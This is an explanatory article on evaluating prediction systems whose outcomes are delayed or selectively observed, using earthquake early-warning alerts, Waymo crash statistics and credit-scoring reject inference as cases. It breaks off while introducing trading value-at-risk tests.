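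Officials first said that at least four stations had detected ground motion. Forty days later, USGS reported in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) that the software had misread data from five stations. Three produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had a malfunctioning seismometer, and the fifth had picked up local noise in a city. ShakeAlert has safeguards against such signals, but USGS admits that they "proved insufficient" and has promised to change how the software recognises false triggers.

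USGS describes this analysis as preliminary, and its statement does not give the number of people alerted. By the time the statement came out, five members of Congress had written to demand an explanation, as Graff (2025) reported in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*. Still, the error was public within minutes, because the absence of an earthquake cannot be hidden.

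### Good scores on small earthquakes

As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each whole step up in magnitude. Of 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more, about three reach magnitude 7. A programme that scores every event will therefore collect nearly all its evidence from earthquakes that do little harm.

*ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ShakeAlert's first tests rewarded the system for matching the catalogue on small and moderate earthquakes. The test of predicted shaking compared maps square by square, and because most squares have weak shaking, they dominated the score. The tests did help make false alerts very rare, which the system needed before it could go public.

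In July 2019, earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, California. In the first, the alert system gave no significant warning to places where shaking reached intensity 6 or more. In the second, about 25–30% of places with intensity 6 could have received a usable warning, but no place with intensity 7 or more could have, even with instant delivery. Data links had failed, but the design was also flawed because the software relied heavily on a magnitude estimate that used only the first four or five seconds of waves from each station. That is long enough to measure a small earthquake, but in a large one the fault may still be breaking. McGuire and colleagues report that the estimate could not have reached 7.1 even if the data links had worked.

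Engineers can test a repair by replaying old earthquakes. They feed stored recordings through the changed software as if the data were arriving live, then compare the new alerts with the known outcome. This lets them test every later version against the same rare earthquake. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning Testing Platform* (Smith, McGuire and Bunn, 2023) describes how the team replays mostly moderate to large earthquakes, including some artificial ones, and then runs the new software on live data for at least two to four weeks. The live run tests the whole system but will usually contain only small earthquakes.

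After Ridgecrest, the team added many more large earthquakes to its tests and began scoring the warning time at places with strong shaking. Version 3 of the software went live in March 2024. In replays of earthquakes above magnitude 7, it could give usable warnings to many places with intensity 7 to 8. These replays leave out the time needed to collect data and deliver alerts, which McGuire and colleagues put at typically about five seconds. This omission is serious because people need five to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on. The team tries to allow for it by requiring a longer warning in its tests.

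The Cape Mendocino earthquake gave version 3 a live test nine months later. The test was hard because the earthquake was offshore, with few stations nearby. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026) found that the first estimate came 15 seconds after the earthquake began and put the magnitude at 5.6. The automatic ShakeAlert entry on USGS's *M 7.0* page lists 6.0, one magnitude unit below the reviewed figure. Large earthquakes are so infrequent that it will take decades to learn how often the system fails in them. Even ten large earthquakes without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule.

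### Turkey, February 2023

At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey. A second large earthquake followed around midday, and more than 55,000 people died. Google's system was live that day and could send two kinds of alert. "Take Action", for stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm, even on Do Not Disturb. "Be Aware", for light shaking, is an ordinary notification that would not wake most people.

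Ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received a "Take Action" alert, with up to 35 seconds to find safety, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Google sent only 469 of these alerts, and about half a million people received the weaker "Be Aware" alert. The system had estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9, and even the upper figure underestimates the energy released by a factor of more than 20,000. The system also underestimated the second earthquake, for which it sent 8,158 "Take Action" alerts and just under four million "Be Aware" alerts.

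According to The Decoder, Google gave three causes. The software examined too short a stretch of data to measure the earthquake's full strength, much as ShakeAlert had at Ridgecrest. Too many phones sent unreliable readings. The weaker alerts also made phones vibrate, which disturbed the sensors measuring the earthquake. This feedback is unusual because the alerts changed the system's measurements without changing the earthquake.

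Researchers at Google later revised the algorithm and tested it in a simulation of the first earthquake. The new version generated 10 million "Take Action" alerts and 67 million "Be Aware" alerts. The rerun is good evidence that the old algorithm was at fault, since the new one did much better on the same earthquake. It is weaker evidence about how the new algorithm will do in the next earthquake, because the researchers already knew what had happened in this one when they made the changes. If they used the phone data recorded that night, the simulation also can't fully reproduce the effect of 77 million phones receiving an alert and people picking them up.

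Some of the 10 million alerts might also have arrived too late. Two Spanish geophysicists note in Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones* that the new algorithm could estimate the magnitude at 7.4 about 24 seconds after the earthquake began. Strong waves travel at 3 to 3.5 km a second, so by then they would have covered 70 to 85 km. People closer than that would have needed an alert based on an earlier, lower estimate.

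### What Google said, and when

In 2023 Google told the BBC that the system had "performed well" and had sent alerts to millions of people before the first earthquake. BBC reporters spoke to hundreds of people in Adana, Iskenderun and Osmaniye but found nobody who had received a warning of that earthquake. Micah Berman, who led the product, told them, "We are confident that this system fired and sent alerts", according to bne IntelliNews. PreventionWeb's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake* quotes a later statement in which Berman said that many factors, including internet connections, affect whether users receive or notice an alert.

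Google reported the failure in July 2025, about 29 months after the earthquake, in the *Science* paper *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* by Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025). The paper's abstract mentions the magnitude 7.8 earthquake only as the largest the system had detected. Google's announcement, *Android Earthquake Alerts* by Stogaitis (2025), used three other earthquakes as examples. The failure became widely known on 28 July, when outlets including Euronews (2025) covered it.

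The BBC did not report when Google first learned of the failure. A basic check would have needed only the system's magnitude estimate, the number of alerts of each kind, and the magnitude that seismologists published that day. Google should have been able to do this check almost at once, even if finding the cause took much longer.

Google replied that every early warning system struggles to tune its algorithms for large earthquakes, and that its own is meant to supplement national systems. Ridgecrest supports the first point. But the critics were mainly concerned with Google's delay in disclosing what had happened. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines was frustrated that the information had taken more than two years to come out. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worried that governments might decide they did not need a warning system because Google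 had one. A government that decided this in 2024 would not have known about the 469 alerts.

USGS can be slow as well. Its detailed study of the Cape Mendocino earthquake appeared 16 months later. But its page on the earthquake has a ShakeAlert entry timed about six minutes after the shaking began, so outsiders could see that the magnitude estimate was too low without waiting for the study. Google had no such public record for Turkey. The BBC also asked Google how its system had performed in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake and had received no response when it published its report.

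Google's usual performance figures would not have shown the failure anyway. Stogaitis reports that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years, but a single very large error barely changes a median. Even in an average over the more than 2,000 earthquakes for which Google had sent alerts, an error of three magnitude units would add only about 0.0015.

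### Marmara: 90% for one alert, almost nothing for the other

Google has since published a much fuller evaluation of its alerts for a smaller earthquake, a magnitude 6.2 in the Sea of Marmara near Istanbul on 23 April 2025. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026) report in the abstract of *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that the system "achieved 90% true positives and 99% precision overall", but these figures apply only to "Be Aware" alerts.

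Mousavi and colleagues calculated these figures by dividing the region into squares about 20 km across and counting the people in each. They counted a square as a success if shaking was felt there and an alert went out before the stronger waves reached its centre. About 36 million people lived in such squares, though only those with a working Android phone could have received the alert.

The "Take Action" alerts failed almost completely. About eight million people experienced shaking of intensity 5 or more, and the alerts missed 99% of them. The other 1% were in areas where the alert came 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking arrived. The system's final magnitude estimate was 6.04, an error of less than 0.2, but this made the "Take Action" area too small to reach the people on land who needed the alert. Most of them had already received a "Be Aware" alert. Many could notice it because it was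 early afternoon, but Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night these notifications would largely have failed to wake people. They write that judging the system mainly by its "Be Aware" alerts "obscures critical performance gaps", a criticism that also applies to their own abstract.

The ground truth was also less certain than for a large earthquake on land. For weak shaking, it came from two shaking maps, two sets of public reports and a survey of people who had searched Google for information about an earthquake. Of 239,779 respondents, 97% had felt it. People who felt nothing seldom search, so the survey can make the shaken area look larger, and more of the alerts at its edge then count as correct. One aftershock was even harder to judge because estimates of its magnitude differed. Google's system put it at 4.13 and sent no alert, while three agencies put it at 4.7, 5.3 and 5.9.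 Whether Google should have sent an alert with strong warnings or only weak ones depends on which agency is right.

Users' answers were less favourable than the calculation. Of the 67,056 people who answered the survey attached to the alert, 50.5% said it had arrived before the shaking. Mousavi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how people perceive events in a crisis, and point out that most delivery delays were under a tenth of a second. But they measured those delays on about 66,000 phones that had helped detect the earthquake and so had a working connection. Alerts may have taken longer to reach the other 16 million or so phones. Google funded the study and keeps the phone data private, so outsiders can't check this.

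A worse limitation, which Mousavi acknowledged in the Harvard interview, is that the survey reaches only people who received an alert. These are selective labels, and in Turkey they would have left out nearly everyone the system failed. The BBC's reporters learned more by asking people in the street.

Two earthquakes even closer in size to Turkey's tested the revised system on 24 June 2026. They struck Venezuela 39 seconds apart, with magnitudes of 7.2 and 7.5, and killed at least 2,295 people by the count in EMSC's *Mw 7.2 and Mw 7.5 VENEZUELA on June 24th 2026* (2026). Within five days, Google announced that its alerts had reached 11.4 million people and that nearly 1.4 million of the alerts were "Take Action", according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026). Videos showed alerts sounding 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. The system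 clearly did far better than in 2023, and Mousavi called it "proof that the system works" in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* by Simon (2026). But the 1.4 million figure counts alerts sent, and to calculate sensitivity, Google would have to publish how many people were in the area of strong shaking and how many of them received the alert in time.

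## Driverless cars: crash reports and the miles between them

A driverless car predicts many times a second where the people and vehicles around it will go, and its sensors show within seconds whether it was right. It takes far longer to find out whether the car hurts fewer people than human drivers do. Injuries are rare, so the comparison requires many millions of miles of driving and a good estimate of how many people human drivers would have hurt over the same miles. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars use machine learning to recognise objects and predict how they will move.

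### Predictions that the car can check itself

Suppose a car predicts that a cyclist will be 20 metres further along the road in four seconds. Four seconds later, the car's cameras and laser scanner record her position. If she has moved only 18.5 metres, the prediction was off by 1.5 metres. The label delay is four seconds, and nobody has to review the case.

The recorded position is an estimate, made in a fraction of a second from a partial view. Engineers can get a better one by processing the recording later, when the software has more time and can use what the sensors captured afterwards. If the car passed a parked van, for example, its sensors may have captured the back first and the side a moment later, and the two views together give the van's true length. Waymo researchers described such a system in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues,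 2021). It detects the objects in each frame, links the detections of each object into a track, and uses the track to correct the object's position and size. Its labels were about as accurate as those drawn by people.

Waymo automatically labelled a public dataset of more than 570 hours of traffic, which Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) presented in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. At ten frames a second, that is over 20 million frames, far too many to label by hand at a reasonable cost.

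The main costs are storage and computing. Suppose a car follows 100 road users and stores six possible paths for each of them ten times a second. With 16 points to a path and eight bytes to a point, the predictions take up about 2.8 gigabytes an hour. A laser scanner that returns a million points a second, at 16 bytes each, produces about 58 gigabytes an hour, and the cameras add more. A company might therefore keep all the predictions but only some of the raw recordings, such as those in which the car braked hard. It would also need to keep a random sample of recordings, because alarming moments alone can't show how often the predictions are wrong overall.

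These checks can miss failures because the same sensors supply both the prediction and the answer. If the sensors miss a pedestrian in the dark, the log contains no prediction, no label and no error. The car also influences the behaviour it predicts, since a cyclist may go ahead only because the car has slowed down. The size of an error is a poor measure of its danger, because an error of half a metre towards the car's path can matter more than one of five metres away from it. Prediction scores are very useful to engineers improving the software, but they can't show how often the car hurts someone.

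### What companies must report

The main public record of harm is a set of crash reports collected by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The order covers both driverless systems and driver assistance, where a person must keep watching the road. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published that May, NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form.

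A company has five days to report a driverless crash after hearing that any of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user;
- an airbag went off;
- a vehicle had to be towed away.

Companies must report other driverless crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage will probably exceed $1,000. They must report less damaging crashes only if their car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. If another driver bumps into a stationary driverless car and does $500 of damage, nobody has to report it to NHTSA.

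Even an unverified allegation of a crash starts the time limit for reporting it. A driverless car can also count as involved in a crash between others, even if it touched nothing, if someone alleges that its driving contributed. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

Most crashes involving driverless fleets are probably reported, because the operator's sensors record the impact. The share is lower for driver assistance, since the cars usually belong to private owners and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash. NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone.

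The reports are also cheap. NHTSA estimates that each takes two hours of staff time and costs about $253. At some 5,500 reports and updates on driverless cars a year, the cost for the whole industry is about $1.4 million.

The public does not see the full crash reports. NHTSA removes the exact day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number. Companies may also ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These are among the details an outside investigator would most want. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla redacted the reasons in its reports on two fatal crashes in which its cars were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on.

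Companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far the cars drive, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the data alone. NHTSA replies that the order is meant to give early warning of defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. Companies also do not have to report near misses, which NHTSA left out because they would add to the reporting burden.

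### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo fills part of the gap voluntarily. It publishes its mileage and the identifiers of its crash reports, so outsiders can repeat its calculations. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. At the human rate, there would have been about 1,023 such crashes over the same distance. Waymo had about 182, or 82% fewer. It had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected at the human rate.

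Waymo estimates the number of human crashes from police records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then raises the human injury rate to account for NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction 74%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. But its comparison of crashes in which an airbag went off uses no correction and also shows 82% fewer, so the result does not depend heavily on this step.

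Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes. This is sensible, but the choice of place has a large effect. The human benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times that for Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar. The Bay Area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers. Without the Bay Area, the same figures give a 73% reduction.

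A less obvious choice is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A Waymo car that hits a human driver after 100 miles has done no worse than they did, yet comparing its record with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous. In 2022, police across the US recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

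To match the police data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. That keeps the comparison fair, but it also excludes any injuries when a Waymo car brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide without hitting it.

### Objections and an outside study

The human benchmark includes people who drive drunk, look at their phones or own old cars with few safety features. A careful driver may reasonably want to know how Waymo compares with careful human drivers. Waymo says that it is measuring its effect on current road safety, and that nobody has good figures for the miles driven by sober people. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. That comparison accounts for the older cars but only partly for drunk driving.

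Another objection is that a taxi between passengers has nobody inside to injure. Waymo has a good answer to this. It says that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. Waymo can't fully answer the objection about time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human traffic data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the hours its cars drive.

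The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo points out that splitting it by version would leave too few crashes in each part, but combining versions means that a worse one could go unnoticed for some time. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a new version would have had only three or four after five million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison. Its researchers had to judge which crashes reported by driverless-car companies were serious enough that police would normally have recorded them. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Of those that did, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives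 the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

With only 64 crashes, the margin of error on Waymo's rate is about 25% either way. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were serious enough to count, which they used in place of police reports. If twice as many of Waymo's crashes had been serious enough, the reduction would have been 37%. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, criticised the study and argued that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. IIHS also has a tie to Waymo, which quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

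The two analyses differ most on individual cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives IIHS's results for three of them, and Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the exception.

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference, according to Waymo | Difference in all police-reportable crashes, according to IIHS |
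|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower | higher |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower | not included |

Waymo's own analysis found its best result in San Francisco, but of the three cities where IIHS found an improvement, San Francisco had the smallest. Waymo counts injury crashes through June 2026, while IIHS counts all police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024. Austin probably contributed few of the miles in the IIHS study, so its result may be mostly chance. Both analyses found a large improvement overall, which is fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often on city streets, although the exact percentage is much less certain.

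### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

In 2016, when companies had only small test fleets, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. Their study, *Driving to Safety*, used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive this far without a death:

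n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost reach this figure, but the calculation works only if there have been no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, saying it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi because it includes rural roads and freeways.

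Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, from (1.96 / 0.2)², which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, so the company added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, reaching 8.8 billion would take more than 40 years. A larger fleet would get there sooner, but the software would have changed many times by then.

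For now, Waymo has to rely on more common outcomes, such as injuries and airbag deployments. Cars that cause far fewer injuries will probably also cause fewer deaths, but a system could avoid ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people. Waymo also simulated its software in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like the earthquake replays, these simulations test known events and can't reveal a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet.

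### Cars in a construction closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Similar incidents had happened before. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driving on freeways without a human driver, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The California restriction will stay until Waymo corrects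 the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. If so, the federal order did not require a report, and the incidents did not change the 82% figure. Even a crash in the closure might not have changed it, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

The low crash rate is compatible with the restriction because Waymo's cars can be safer than human drivers on city streets and still have a dangerous fault on freeways, where traffic is fast and people may be working on foot behind the cones. If a human driver misreads a closure, the next driver may well get it right, but every car with the same software may make the same error. The state did not need a statistically reliable rate to act on such a fault.

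Crash reports have missed other faults of this kind. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and the petitioner's evidence was three links to video footage. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that earlier, in July, the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles. If a car blocks an ambulance, a patient may die because of the delay even though there is no crash to report.

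NHTSA looks at complaints and news stories as well as crash reports, and the school-zone petition shows that this can work. But it depends on a witness noticing the incident and preferably filming it. Waymo has more complete records and can search them for hard braking or vehicles passing too close. Those searches would still miss a car that mistook a closed lane for an open one and drove along it smoothly. To find such cases, Waymo would have to compare its routes with a record that its cars did not make, such as road authorities' logs of when and where they closed each lane.

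## Bank models: loan defaults and daily trading losses

A bank can log every decision its credit-scoring model makes, but it learns the outcome only for people who get a loan, and usually only after a year. It can check its trading risk model every evening by comparing what the trading desk made or lost that day with the loss the model estimated the day before.

Some lenders score applicants using machine learning and thousands of inputs, while others add up points from a short table. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) builds two scorecards from the same 150,000 records, one partly by software and the other by hand. The trading model uses statistics to estimate how much the bank could lose in a day, and people do not usually call it AI.

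### Waiting a year for an answer

Lenders have to define when a loan has failed, because no single moment marks it. They commonly count a borrower as in default once payments are 90 days overdue. *Selection Bias Reduction in Credit Scoring Models* (Ditrich, 2015) used data from a large Czech bank that counted a credit-card customer as bad if this happened within the first 12 months and the overdue amount was at least 500 koruna, or about $20.

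Under this definition, a bank may be able to record a default after a few months, but it can't label a loan good until the full year has passed, because the borrower may still default. If it checks after six months, it will have labels for only some of the defaults and none of the good loans. If it counts everyone who hasn't yet defaulted as good, the model will look better than it is. Even a full-year check misses some defaults, since it counts a borrower who stops paying in month 14 as good.

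### What the refused applicants hide

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, the bank accepts 700, and 21 of those default. The default rate among borrowers is 3%. To find the rate for all applicants, the bank would have to know whether the 300 people it refused would have defaulted. If all of them would have repaid, the rate is 21 out of 1,000, or 2.1%. If all of them would have defaulted, it is 321 out of 1,000, or 32.1%. The bank can't tell from its records where the rate falls within that range.

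The width of this range, 30 percentage points, is the share of applicants the bank refused. The range would be just as wide with ten times as many applicants if the bank refused the same share, and it is wider for lenders that refuse a larger share. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses records from the American online lender LendingClub, which in 2012 received 390,644 applications and made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. The same calculation puts the default rate among all applicants between 2.2% and 88.6%.

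The model's accuracy is just as uncertain. If each refusal counts as an alert that the applicant would default, the model's precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and its sensitivity anywhere from 0% to 93% (300 out of 321), because the bank can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted. A bank with few defaults may have an excellent model, or it may be turning away hundreds of good customers.

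Outcomes that are known only for some cases, such as repayment by approved loan applicants, are called selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues' 2017 study of bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial. Police records have a similar gap when a gunshot sensor misses a shooting and nobody calls. The 2025 paper also cites research showing that testing a model only on approved loan applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

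A bank can narrow the range by assuming that accepted and refused applicants who look alike on paper are not too different. Mansouri expresses this as a limit, Γ, on how many times higher or lower the odds of default can be among the refused. If p is the default rate among borrowers, the rate among similar refused applicants can be at most

Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

Suppose all 1,000 applicants look alike on paper. With p = 0.03 and Γ = 2, at most 5.8% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, which puts the default rate for all applicants at 3.8% or less. With Γ = 10, that overall limit rises to 9.2%. The calculation is exact, but Γ has to come from outside the data because the bank can't tell from its records whether 2 is a better value than 10.

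### Inferring the missing outcomes

Lenders often try to fill in the missing outcomes for applicants they refused, a practice called reject inference. In a simple version, the lender trains a model on its borrowers and uses it to score the refused applicants. It labels those above a set risk as defaults and the rest as non-defaults, then trains a new model on all applicants. Another version, parcelling, groups the refused applicants into bands by score and assigns each band a default rate, usually higher than that of borrowers with the same scores. Both methods cost little because the lender already has the applications, but it must keep personal data on people it turned away.

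The main objection to reject inference is that the model itself infers whether rejected applicants would have defaulted, though it has no repayment data for them. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that nobody can measure the accuracy of inferred outcomes while the real ones are unknown.

Some statistical methods try to solve this with a "shadow variable", a fact about applicants that predicts default but does not directly affect the bank's decision. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a study of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and found no usable shadow variable. Bücker argues this was to be expected because a bank that selects well already uses whatever predicts default.

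To test reject inference properly, researchers need a lender that has approved people it would normally refuse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from one such lender, Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the borrowers it had accepted in the usual way.

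The simple bounds show that Monedo's other records are incomplete. They contain 39,579 accepted and 18,047 refused applicants. Even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been 58%, below the 66% in the random sample. The records probably leave out many refusals, since 69% of the applicants in them were accepted, whereas Kozodoi and colleagues give Monedo's historical acceptance rate as 20–40%.

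They trained models using different ways of handling the refused applicants and tested each model on the random sample. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good borrower. The last column is an average over acceptance rates between 20% and 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Default rate among those the model would accept |
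|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All labelled as defaults | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Labelled by credit-bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' own method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Their method discards the refused applicants who are most and least like existing borrowers, then labels only those whose outcomes a first model predicts with confidence. Only four of the nine corrections, including this one, did better overall than ignoring refused applicants. The method's inventors ran the test, and several of them had worked at Monedo, but the random sample makes their evidence much stronger than a test on borrowers alone. *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection* describes earlier results from a lender that had accepted almost everyone. The possible gain was modest there too, and one common technique made the models worse.

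Inferred outcomes were more useful for estimating how well a model works. Kozodoi and colleagues randomly assigned each refused applicant an outcome, using the probability of default from an existing score. They calculated the model's accuracy on all applicants, repeated the process many times and averaged the results. Estimates based on borrowers alone typically differed from the true AUC by 0.12, compared with 0.01 for the new method.

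In the profit simulation, choosing the acceptance rate with the better estimate raised profit by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, and the training method raised it by up to 2.1 cents. But the estimate depends on the old scores, and other lenders can't tell whether theirs are good enough without a random sample.

### Using other lenders' records

Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau or another lender may know whether they repaid. The lender that refused them has to pay for this information and be allowed to use it. The information is a real outcome, but for a different loan, perhaps a smaller one at a higher interest rate. People whom every lender refused have no such record, and they are probably among the riskiest.

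A common shortcut is to use the credit bureau's score instead of actual repayments, which replaces one model's prediction with another's. In a test by Kozodoi and colleagues, this shortcut led to a higher default rate than leaving refused applicants out. Actual repayment records might have done better.

A lender that can afford only some of the missing records should start with those that would narrow the bounds most for their cost. Mansouri tested this by hiding known loan outcomes and then recovering about 16% of them. Choosing them this way typically removed 61% of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors, compared with 16% for a random choice.

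### Lending to a random few

The bank can also lend to a random few of the people it would normally refuse and wait a year to see who defaults. This sampled checking produces real outcomes for the bank's own loans. Suppose the bank lends to 30 of the 300 refused applicants and nine default. The Wilson interval for the default rate among all the refused is then 17% to 48%, so most of them would probably have repaid. The rate for all applicants is between about 7% and 16%, a much narrower range than 2.1% to 32.1%.

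The cost depends on how risky these applicants are. Kozodoi and colleagues' profit calculation assumes an average loan of $375, interest of about 17%, and, in one example, that the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. On those figures, if 66% of a sample defaults, the lender loses about 21 cents per dollar lent, or $80 for each outcome label. Monedo would have lost about $158,000 on its 1,967 loans.

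Ditrich tested how many such loans a bank needs. The Czech bank in the study had offered credit cards to randomly chosen customers in 2012 and turned away only about 5%, so it had outcomes for nearly everyone. Ditrich pretended that the bank had refused the riskier half. A model trained only on the safer half had an AUC of 0.695. Adding a random fifth of the "refused" customers raised this to 0.753, close to the 0.761 of a model trained on everyone. Adding another fifth raised it only to 0.756.

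The expected revenue from the first extra fifth was more than four times the expected loss, so the experiment would have paid for itself. But only about 8% of this bank's customers defaulted, and Ditrich had to assume what share of them would pay interest. Choosing fewer of the riskier applicants reduced the expected loss by 23% but gave a lower AUC, 0.739. That version accepted nobody from the riskiest tenth of customers, so the bank still wouldn't learn how often they default.

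There is also an ethical objection to lending to people the bank expects to default, since a default can make it harder for them to borrow later. The objection is even more serious when a hospital leaves patients out of a programme at random. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study*, which reports on work by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank supervisor, describes a way to limit the damage. Some large lenders briefly approved everyone, but gave low credit limits to people they would have refused. The low limit can also change the outcome, since someone who can repay $200 may be unable to repay $5,000.

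### Trading losses: a result every day

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses on their trading. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lets a bank calculate part of this requirement with its own model if the model passes certain tests. One test compares the bank's daily losses with its value at risk, the loss that its trading should exceed on only one day in a hundred. If the model estimates value at risk at $10 million and the bank loses $12 million the next day, that day counts as a breach.

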